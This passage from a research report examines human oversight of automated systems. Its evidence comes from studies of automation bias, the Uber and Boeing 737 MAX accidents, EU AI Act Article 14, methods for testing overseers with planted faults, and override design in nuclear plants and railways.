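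Evidence that people lose skill is thinner. A 2026 review of skill loss in medicine by Heudel, Crochet and Filori cites a study of doctors looking for growths called adenomas during colonoscopy. After regular use of AI, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The review calls the study a randomised trial, but Sánchez, who appraised it in detail, describes a retrospective comparison of the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced AI, covering 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors. A different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. The result is a reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it doesn't show that the loss lasts.

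The best measurements of how long people need to take back control come from research on automated driving. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found mean takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. People were slower when holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the car alerted them with sound or vibration or when they had practised a takeover. Many of these experiments simulated emergencies, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over in their own time. The median was about 4.6 seconds for those watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds.

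Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are fully in control. Merat and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator experiment that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. Takeover times that stop at the first touch of the wheel or pedal therefore understate how long a safe handover takes.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, but an operator behind the wheel could steer or brake at any moment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

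| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded her earlier movements at each change |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent, and a programmed one-second delay began |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
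| 0.2 | The alert sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

But the interface was useless in this emergency. Uber had added the one-second delay because the system raised too many false alarms, but even without it the alert would have come too late. At about 44 mph, a surprised driver who needs 1.7 seconds to start braking must hear an alert about three seconds before impact to stop in time. The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was relying on the operator to notice the hazard without help from the car, so the operator had to watch an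 empty road at night as carefully as if driving.

Uber had also removed other protections. It had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, it seldom checked recordings of what operators were doing, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

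The operator could brake at any time, which is more power than the every-decision reading requires. But that power was useless unless the operator was paying attention, and Uber had done little to keep the operator attentive.

### Policies without evidence

Ben Green based his argument about agencies avoiding accountability, discussed earlier in connection with blame, on a survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) groups these policies by what they require. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep discretion to depart from the software's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect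 of them. They struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and they often override the good ones.

Green would therefore require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate and to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This seems to put the burden of proof in the right place. An agency that relies on overseers to catch errors should be able to say how many they catch, but the policies in the survey did not require this.

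Override records can't supply that figure, as the Durham police example showed. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that advisers at the Polish employment offices changed the program's category in fewer than one case in a hundred. That rate is consistent with their workload and training, but it doesn't prove that they deferred to the program.

Experiments with officials have also produced more encouraging results than the medical ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they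 took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to detect benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually careful.

In a *Lancet* opinion article, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) complains, much as Green does, that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often make oversight in health care "symbolic rather than substantive". The knee experiment shows that oversight can be substantive, at least when people have the images in front of them and know how to read them.

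### Where people improve on the machine

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about suspected child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. The system miscalculated some scores because of a technical fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. If the reviewers of the school in Minab saw only the main targeting database, they had no such independent information.

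The value of human involvement also depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone in tasks where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found in a simulation that withholding a model's weakest predictions improved joint performance when the human was better than the model, but not when the model was better.

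This is a problem for anyone who wants a human to be able to overrule every decision, since organisations have most reason to install a machine when it outperforms their staff. In a trial that Sánchez reports, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't measure whether the physicians dismissed good advice or failed to get it from the model. Either way, having the final say left those with access 16 percentage points below the model, and newer models have made ignoring good advice more harmful.

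Many judges make the opposite error to automation bias and overrule an algorithm when they should follow it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied US judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and their overrides were mostly no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better. An average would hide this difference, so an organisation needs to measure each reviewer's performance before deciding who can overrule the machine.

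People sometimes ignore a machine for good reason. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals had installed. When outsiders tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88 per cent of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A nurse who stops reacting to such alerts is acting reasonably, but will also ignore the one in eight that is right.

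The largest trials of AI in medicine include a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. The reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and cancers surfaced between screenings no more often than with the usual reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women in which detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000. These results are a strong reason to use the AI, but they don't show how many of its errors the radiologists caught, because the comparison was with human readers and not with the AI working alone.

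Sánchez suggests that people do well in screening and badly with difficult written cases because screening results are easier to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much work as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. It also cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided. If Sánchez is right, the power to overrule is most useful when a person can quickly check the output against something other than the machine.

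### What remedies achieve

Much of the advice on reducing automation bias comes without measurements of its effect. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the published reviews it examined generally recommend remedies without assessing how well they work. Dratsch, for example, suggested in the RSNA press release that systems should show their confidence levels and that users should learn how the system reasons and feel accountable for their decisions. Other researchers have tested versions of all three suggestions.

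In the knee experiment, clinicians saw the AI's confidence level next to each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI when that level was low. The AI still misled them most often when it showed a confidence of only 25 per cent.

Explanations also do little to help people catch a machine's errors. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed nine written cases of hospital patients. According to their 2023 paper, a deliberately biased AI model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73 per cent. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

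Accountability has more support, though the evidence comes from students in a laboratory. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In personnel selection, *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the AI's output. Accountability probably helps by making people verify more thoroughly.

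Training has had mixed results. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The course didn't fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because there was no untrained group.

Letting people experience a machine's errors during training looks more promising than telling them about errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards. But none of them checked everything they should have, and some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. The effect may also fade if the machine then works perfectly for a year, which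 would be a reason to plant known errors in everyday work.

Making people judge before they see the machine's answer reduces deference, but it has drawbacks. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs that forced people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's answer, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. In a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded their own opinion first agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They would catch more errors but also reject more good advice, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the machine errs and how serious each mistake is.

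Heudel and colleagues mention pathology experiments in which more than 30 per cent of participants under time pressure abandoned a correct initial diagnosis after seeing a wrong AI suggestion.

The Peking researchers propose withholding the AI's diagnosis where it is more likely to mislead than to help. They estimated that hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have cut the errors they blamed on automation bias from 132 to 77, while losing only 27 of the 833 corrections the AI had prompted. Total errors would have fallen from 290 to 265. The researchers calculated these figures by recombining the two rounds of readings, so the method still needs a trial.

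### A legal duty to be aware

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, and they found no explanation for the choice in the legislative history. The article doesn't mention the opposite problem of overseers distrusting good advice, as many of the judges did.

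Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that Article 14 puts the duty to enable awareness of the bias on the wrong organisation, the provider, or should at least put it on the deployer too. The bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the deployer sets the workload and chooses the staff. A provider can write an excellent warning and still have no influence over a bank that gives its loan officer 500 files a day.

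The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving automation bias requires knowing the right decision. In the knee experiment, the right answer came from surgery or a panel of senior specialists, and each clinician had also read every scan without the AI. A court looking at one refused loan has neither a known right answer nor a decision the loan officer made without the AI, so it can't tell whether the officer deferred to the AI or independently agreed with it.

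Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias, and suggest that European standards refer to the current state of research so that both providers and deployers have to follow it. A standard based on that research would have to require more than awareness. The clinicians who read the knee scans had seen examples of the AI's mistakes and been warned about relying on it, but it still misled them. Article 14 requires providers to make roughly this level of awareness possible.

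## What must an interface provide for oversight to be real, and how can that be tested?

Overseers need to be aware of automation bias, and they need an interface that shows them what the system is doing while there is still time to act and gives them a control that reduces the harm. The employer has to make sure they have the knowledge, alertness, authority and will to use that control. A dashboard and a stop button may provide very little of this. The most direct test is to plant known faults and count how many the overseers catch.

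### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions also work as a specification, and the table suggests who can supply each one.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | What the interface can supply | What the employer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
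| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference to the risk | Working controls to change an output, take over or stop | Authority and time to use them |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the right action | The system's state, inputs and uncertainty, and alarms | Training and expertise in the subject |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | A manageable pace, reminders to take breaks | Rest, reasonable shifts and a job that holds attention |
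| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risks while giving other interests their due | A clear picture of the overseer's task | Careful selection, and incentives that don't punish stepping in |

An overseer who lacks any one of these is ineffective, so a better screen won't make an exhausted overseer effective. How much of each they need depends on the job. A factory robot that works beside people might need a stop button or manual controls. For a program that assesses university applicants, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and report the problem to the provider. Self-control doesn't require long deliberation. Sterz and colleagues count reflexively hitting the stop button, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, as a real decision.

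They also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Five are features of the system's design, such as intervention options and understandable outputs, and affect only the overseer's power and knowledge. The overseer's self-control and intentions depend on factors such as training, tiredness, motivation and the design of the job. The list is illustrative and based more on argument than measurement, but it suggests that a provider cannot ensure effective oversight through system design alone.

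Overseers' intentions are easy to overlook, and the AI Act hardly addresses them directly. A hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and prevent unfair rejections has conflicting duties if fairness means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. Overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. People in badly designed jobs may instead override good outputs to feel needed.

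### Showing what the system is doing

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, calls controllability a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". A system is controllable if it represents its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and executes the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

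An interface fails the first condition if it has a stop button but no useful information, and the second if it is a dashboard without controls. A system can meet both conditions without any human oversight, because the specification allows the controller to be another machine. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* applies the specification to critical infrastructure and concludes that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

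The specification recommends that designers define states that mean something for the task, that qualified people can observe, and that last long enough to test. It also classes uncertain states as unsafe, so a display should not keep showing the last good reading in green after a sensor fails. If it does, the overseer will think the system is safe when nobody knows whether it is.

Overseers also need to see what went into a decision. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 mentions interpreting outputs but not inputs. In a hiring example from *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a program transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager who sees only a score of 43 cannot tell whether the applicant was weak or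 the recording was poor. The manager in the example therefore gets a tool that warns about audio quality and transcription errors.

The same framework divides monitoring into three questions: whether the relevant information is available in time, whether the overseer can pick it out, and whether they interpret it correctly. A confidence score may be available and prominent and still be misinterpreted, as it was by the clinicians who read knee scans.

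#### Where to set an alarm

Alarms help people pick out what matters, but a more sensitive alarm misses fewer faults at the expense of more false alarms. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and ten are wrong. A sensitive alarm flags nine wrong decisions and 99 correct ones, so only one alarm in 12 is real. A stricter alarm flags seven wrong decisions and ten correct ones, so about two in five are real.

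If the overseer can check every alarm, the sensitive setting catches nine errors a day, two more than the strict setting. If they have time for only half of the 108 alarms, they will catch four or five errors on average, compared with seven under the strict setting. The sensitive setting is better only if they check more than about 78 per cent of its alarms (seven divided by nine). A provider therefore cannot set the threshold properly without knowing how many people the deployer will assign to check alarms.

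### Taking over, adjusting and stopping

ISO/IEC uses the term "control points" for the parts of an interface where someone can apply control, such as switches, functions and signal receivers. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of these points and another takes them over. The new controller may not yet be ready to use them well, since the driving experiments showed that people can take the wheel long before they steer steadily. A good interface therefore confirms who controls what, and warns the new controller early enough to understand the situation before taking over.

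*Keeping an Eye on AI* uses air traffic control to show how much lies between accepting a machine's advice and shutting it down. In its example, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, works out where each aircraft will go, warns of possible collisions and recommends routes that avoid them. A controller can:

- accept a recommendation, change part of it or replace it;
- check it with pilots, ground staff or a supervisor;
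- temporarily disable one AI function and go back to manual procedures for that task;
- pass the problem to technical support.

Supervisors can also split a busy sector of airspace between controllers or merge quiet ones. This changes the workload without touching any individual decision.

Overseers are more likely to act if the interface lets them intervene partially, by slowing the system down or switching off one function. A total shutdown is expensive, so an overseer with no other option will wait until they are sure, which may be too late. An overseer who can intervene partially can act on a suspicion.

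Air traffic also shows the limits of a stop button, because aircraft in flight "cannot be parked or paused". Many organisations have a basic backup system that does just enough for every aircraft to land if the main system fails. For controllers, the safe state is one in which they can clear the sky in an orderly way, and someone has to build the means of reaching that state before a failure.

ISO/IEC also describes an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which a system cannot receive or carry out instructions, for example because a connection has failed. A remote stop button would then be useless, so a careful designer would make the machine enter a safe state by itself when it loses contact.

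### Recording what people did

Air traffic control systems log everything controllers do, including what they say to pilots. Such logs matter because oversight happens in several layers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes at least three. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, engineers and experienced users look for patterns across many cases, and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers check that the organisation meets its legal duties, and they can demand evidence or suspend the system.

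Suppose controllers in several sectors each reject an odd route, and each sees only that one bad suggestion. An engineer who can compare the rejections and check a log of the wind estimates behind each route may find a single cause and fix it. Without the log, controllers would keep correcting the same fault one route at a time.

To be useful after an accident, a log should also record what the overseer could see at the time. Otherwise investigators learn that someone pressed "accept", but not whether the screen showed any reason not to.

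The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. For air traffic control, the researchers listed unclear responsibilities and heavy workload as ways oversight could fail. These exercises were done on paper, so they show that the template raises useful questions, but not that organisations using it catch more errors.

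### What overseers asked for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) asked people who had just overseen an AI system what they wanted from an interface. The 12 participants were computer science students and psychology researchers who had all graded students' work before. They worked in groups of three, over two two-hour sessions. OpenAI's o4-mini model had graded 41 answers to each of two exercises, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its grades, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

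Most of them began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and later agreed it would be better to concentrate on a subset, such as answers with full marks or none, or those from students just below the pass mark.

The participants mainly wanted to understand their own role, to know the AI's strengths and how it reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people and the AI. All four groups designed ways to sort or group the answers. Two groups also chose a single button to finish the task instead of an accept or reject button for each test, which they thought would draw them back into grading.

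This is a problem for the view that oversight means approving each decision. If overseers must approve every output, conscientious ones may redo the machine's work until they run out of time. But an interface can drop the required approval and still let overseers change a decision. One group wanted overseers to ask the AI to grade again instead of correcting a mark themselves. That would make their role clearer, but a wrongly failed student would still depend on the system that made the mistake.

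The workshops also showed how intentions affect which errors people catch. One participant felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another cared mostly about grades that were too strict, because "too many points do not hurt the student". An overseer who thinks like this will correct only the grades that are too strict, however good the interface is.

The study offers design ideas but little evidence that they work, because the participants drew their interfaces on paper and nobody measured whether the designs would help people catch more errors. Some features that people like may even hinder oversight. Two groups gave the AI a friendly character, in one case a penguin that danced at good answers, and Faas and colleagues warn that human-like features can encourage people to rely on the AI too much.

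### The switches on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an override that could disconnect the faulty automation, but 346 people died in two crashes. A function called MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that a high reading from a single sensor could activate it. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

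To end the cycle, the pilots had to use two cutout switches between the seats. These disconnected the tail's electric motor from both the automation and the pilots' own switches, so the crew had to adjust the tail by hand. Three crews faced a faulty sensor.

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's previous flight | Countered several movements, used the cutout switches, reconnected the motor, saw the problem return and disconnected it again | Landed |
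| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered two movements, then apparently used the cutout switches, but reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact | Crashed, killing 157 |

Boeing had given pilots no specific training on MCAS. According to the magazine Flying, it expected them to recognise a malfunction as "runaway trim", a familiar fault in which the tail keeps moving without a command. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive referring crews to the runaway trim procedure, so the Ethiopian crew had better guidance than the Lion Air crews.

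But the situation didn't look like an ordinary case of runaway trim. The bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew got a general caution warning as well. None of these alerts identified the cause. The crew that landed safely worked through three checklists.

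In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and take "immediate action". According to a US House of Representatives committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, pilots were assumed under federal guidance to respond within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

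Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the faulty sensor, so the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts did not go off. These pilots had a much clearer problem to solve than the crews in the air.

The crews had causal power, at least early on, but the interface gave them poor knowledge of what was wrong. Stopping the automation also wasn't enough to make the aircraft safe. After the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, which froze the trim in a dangerous position, the aircraft still tended to dive, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. An interface should therefore let operators return the system to a safe state as well as stop the automation.

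Boeing's planned repair relied less on the pilots. According to Shepardson (2019), the FAA's deputy head told Congress that MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could operate only once until the problem was completely resolved. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees in one crash and about 59 in the other, so that limit would have kept MCAS off in both. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the NTSB also asked the FAA to require better ways of checking assumptions about how pilots respond. Such checks would help with faults that nobody has yet thought to guard against.

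### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a dilemma in checking whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. A checklist is easy to apply, but the auditor may certify oversight that doesn't work. For example, the 737 MAX would have passed an item on whether the crew could disconnect the automation.

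Lengthening the checklist doesn't solve the problem, because items on skills, working hours and screen layouts could be added indefinitely. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible.

The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs and respond correctly. This gives real evidence, but it takes money and people who know how to run such studies, so small companies would struggle most. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and it isn't clear how often to repeat the test when the software or staff change.

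Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems too lenient for systems that can injure people. A checklist is a quick way to reject a system that has no working stop button, but a good score shows very little about whether anyone would press the button in time.

The number of faults needed for a test also depends on the question. Researchers need about 290 faults for each interface to distinguish reliably between one that helps people catch 70 per cent of faults and one that helps them catch 80 per cent (with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power). Testing whether one team at one workplace meets a minimum standard can take far fewer.

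### A test with planted faults

Airports already run such tests. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A bank could add invented applications with known errors to an officer's normal queue, and a factory or an airline could use a simulator. The tester must make sure a missed fault harms nobody.

The tester knows the right answer because they created the fault. In ordinary cases, not knowing the right answer is the main obstacle to proving automation bias. This method doesn't work for every risk. A tester can plant a refusal based on a misread salary, but people can disagree about whether a pattern of refusals is unfair.

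The faults should cover the different ways in which oversight can fail.

| Planted fault | Good response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong output with a high confidence score | Overrule it | The overseer relies on the score |
| Bad data affecting a whole batch | Suspend the system | The overseer sees cases but not patterns |
| A fault that triggers no alarm | Find it anyway | The overseer waits for alarms |
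| Several alarms from one broken sensor | Identify the cause and act on it | The interface hides what matters |
| A stop button that doesn't work | Notice, and use the backup | Nobody has practised the backup |

Three measures matter most. The first is the share of faults that the overseer catches and deals with before harm becomes unavoidable. The second is how long they take to respond, including their slowest responses, since a single response can come too late even when the average is fast. The third is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, since otherwise an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

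#### How many faults

If an overseer's true catch rate is p, the chance that they catch n independent faults in a row is pⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least p, the tester needs enough faults to bring this chance down to 5 per cent or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

For a catch rate of 90 per cent, n is 29, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If the tester allows one miss, n rises.

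| Catch rate to demonstrate | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The tester must set the number of faults and permitted misses beforehand, because anyone allowed unlimited retakes will eventually pass. A fail is weaker evidence than a pass, because someone who catches 95 per cent of faults would still miss at least one of the 29 in more than three out of four tests. An employer who wants an estimate rather than a pass or fail needs about 81 faults to measure a catch rate near 70 per cent to within ten percentage points.

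False interventions can be much harder to measure. In the earlier example of a system that errs once in a thousand decisions, reviewers could wrongly overturn at most about 0.07 per cent of its correct ones. To show with the same confidence that they stay within that limit, they would have to judge about 4,300 correct decisions without wrongly overturning one. At three minutes each, this would take one person 36 working days. It makes more sense to collect this evidence from ordinary work by having a second person examine the overrides without knowing who made them.

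Planting errors too often also distorts the result, because people watch more closely when they expect errors. A loan officer who checks 36 files a day, one in a hundred of them wrong, meets a real error about every three days. Adding one planted error a day makes errors almost four times as common. One a week is more realistic, but one officer would need over a year to reach 59 planted errors. A team of 14 officers, each with one planted error a week, would reach 59 in just over four weeks.

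That tests the team, though, and not each officer. Results from the same person also tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the formula assumes. To correct for this, the tester should divide the total number of faults by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of faults each person sees and r is the correlation between results from the same person. With ten officers, 30 faults each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 faults provide about as much information as 77 independent ones.

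When an overseer misses a fault, the tester can find out which condition was lacking by running a similar case and telling them that it contains a fault. If they now catch it, the problem was probably attention. If they still can't find it, they lack information or training. If they find it but can't stop it in time, the controls are too slow. If they noticed the fault the first time but let it pass, the employer should ask what they feared would happen if they intervened.

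Even in a well-run test, showing that overseers catch 99.9 per cent of faults would require planting nearly 3,000 faults and having the overseers catch every one. A system that is safe only with overseers that good needs some other protection.

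## How do safety-critical industries divide authority between people and machines?

Safety-critical industries divide authority between people and machines one function at a time, rather than relying on overseers who catch 99.9 per cent of faults. They deliberately prevent operators from overriding some safety functions. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. On a modern train, for example, the driver controls the speed, but a computer brakes if the train goes too fast, and the driver can't simply cancel that braking.

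*Resilience Meets Autonomy* recommends a similar division for electricity grids. Software would balance loads within milliseconds, because people are too slow to stop a cascading failure. After a blackout, when there is more time, a person would approve each step in restoring power where a mistake could cause serious damage.

| Safety function | Can a person start it? | Can a person cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
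| Reactor shutdown | Yes | Not before it is complete |
| Automatic train braking | Yes, with the driver's own brake | Not until the train has slowed or stopped |
| Collision-avoidance commands in aircraft | No | The air traffic controller can't; the pilot may, if obeying would endanger the aircraft |
| Limits on how far an airliner can bank | No, they are always on | On a Boeing, yes, with extra force; on an Airbus, not in normal operation |
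| Emergency braking in a car | Yes, with the pedal | Yes, with a deliberate action |

### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's protection system measures quantities such as power and pressure, and shuts the reactor down when one of them crosses a fixed limit. Most reactors do this by inserting neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Once a shutdown starts, it has to finish. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes a 1971 engineering standard that defines a protective function to include "the initiation and completion of the protective action". *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide from the NRC's predecessor, the US Atomic Energy Commission, applies the same rule to shutdowns that a person starts. A later standard, IEEE 603, kept the requirement, and the NRC wrote the standard's 1991 edition into US regulations. Operators can return the system to normal only by a separate,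 deliberate action.

The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, which sets out the UN nuclear agency's design requirements, has a broader rule that the design must prevent operators from undermining the protection system but must not counteract correct actions they take in an accident. Automatic systems must also cope without human help for a justified period after an accident begins. In Britain and Germany this period is customarily 30 minutes, so designers have to give operators half an hour to work out what is wrong, rather than ask whether they can react in the time available. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety analysis can't count on it.

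In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, but the operators soon cut the flow because a misleading instrument reading suggested there was too much water. A lamp on the control panel showed that the valve had received the command to close, not that it had closed. About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

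Designers can't lock operators out of emergency cooling as completely as they can lock them out of a reactor shutdown, because crews may need to adjust the coolant flow for hours. The operators at Three Mile Island needed better instruments and training as well as a rule against interfering with the cooling.

According to the NRC, the reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically on 22 and 25 February 1983 because poor maintenance had worn out the relays that should have opened two circuit breakers. Operators shut it down manually both times. The manual switch also worked the breakers through a second device, which the automatic system did not use. The NRC later had plants of this type connect the automatic signal to that device as well.

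The two accidents support giving people more power to start protective actions than to stop them. A needless shutdown costs money and puts some strain on the plant, while a missed or interrupted one can release radiation. Operators can therefore shut a reactor down because they suspect a problem, but they can't interrupt a shutdown just because they suspect it is unnecessary.

### Railways

A train travelling at 160 km/h that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 1,400 metres to stop. If the driver starts braking fully only 1,200 metres before a red signal, the train will still pass it at about 62 km/h. Given the train's speed, its braking power and the distance to the signal, a computer can therefore calculate when it must apply the brakes itself.

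The European Train Control System continuously monitors a train's speed. It warns a driver who goes too fast and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't slow down. After emergency braking, the driver can't release the brakes until the train has stopped or, where the national railway allows it, dropped below the permitted speed.

Trains sometimes have to pass a stop signal, such as when the signal is broken, so the system has an override that the driver may use with the signaller's permission. By default, the train must be standing still when the driver activates the override, its speed is then limited to 30 km/h, and the override expires after 60 seconds or 200 metres. These limits let the driver get past a faulty signal while preventing the train from running through a junction at full speed.

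An unrestricted override is more dangerous. In March 2015, the brakes of a steam-hauled excursion train in Wiltshire, England, came on automatically because the driver had not acknowledged a warning in time. The only control that would cancel the braking was a valve that also disabled the system for stopping the train at red signals. The crew used it to avoid stopping, and the train ran past the next red signal and stopped across Wootton Bassett junction, which another train had just cleared. Nobody was hurt.

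### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite.

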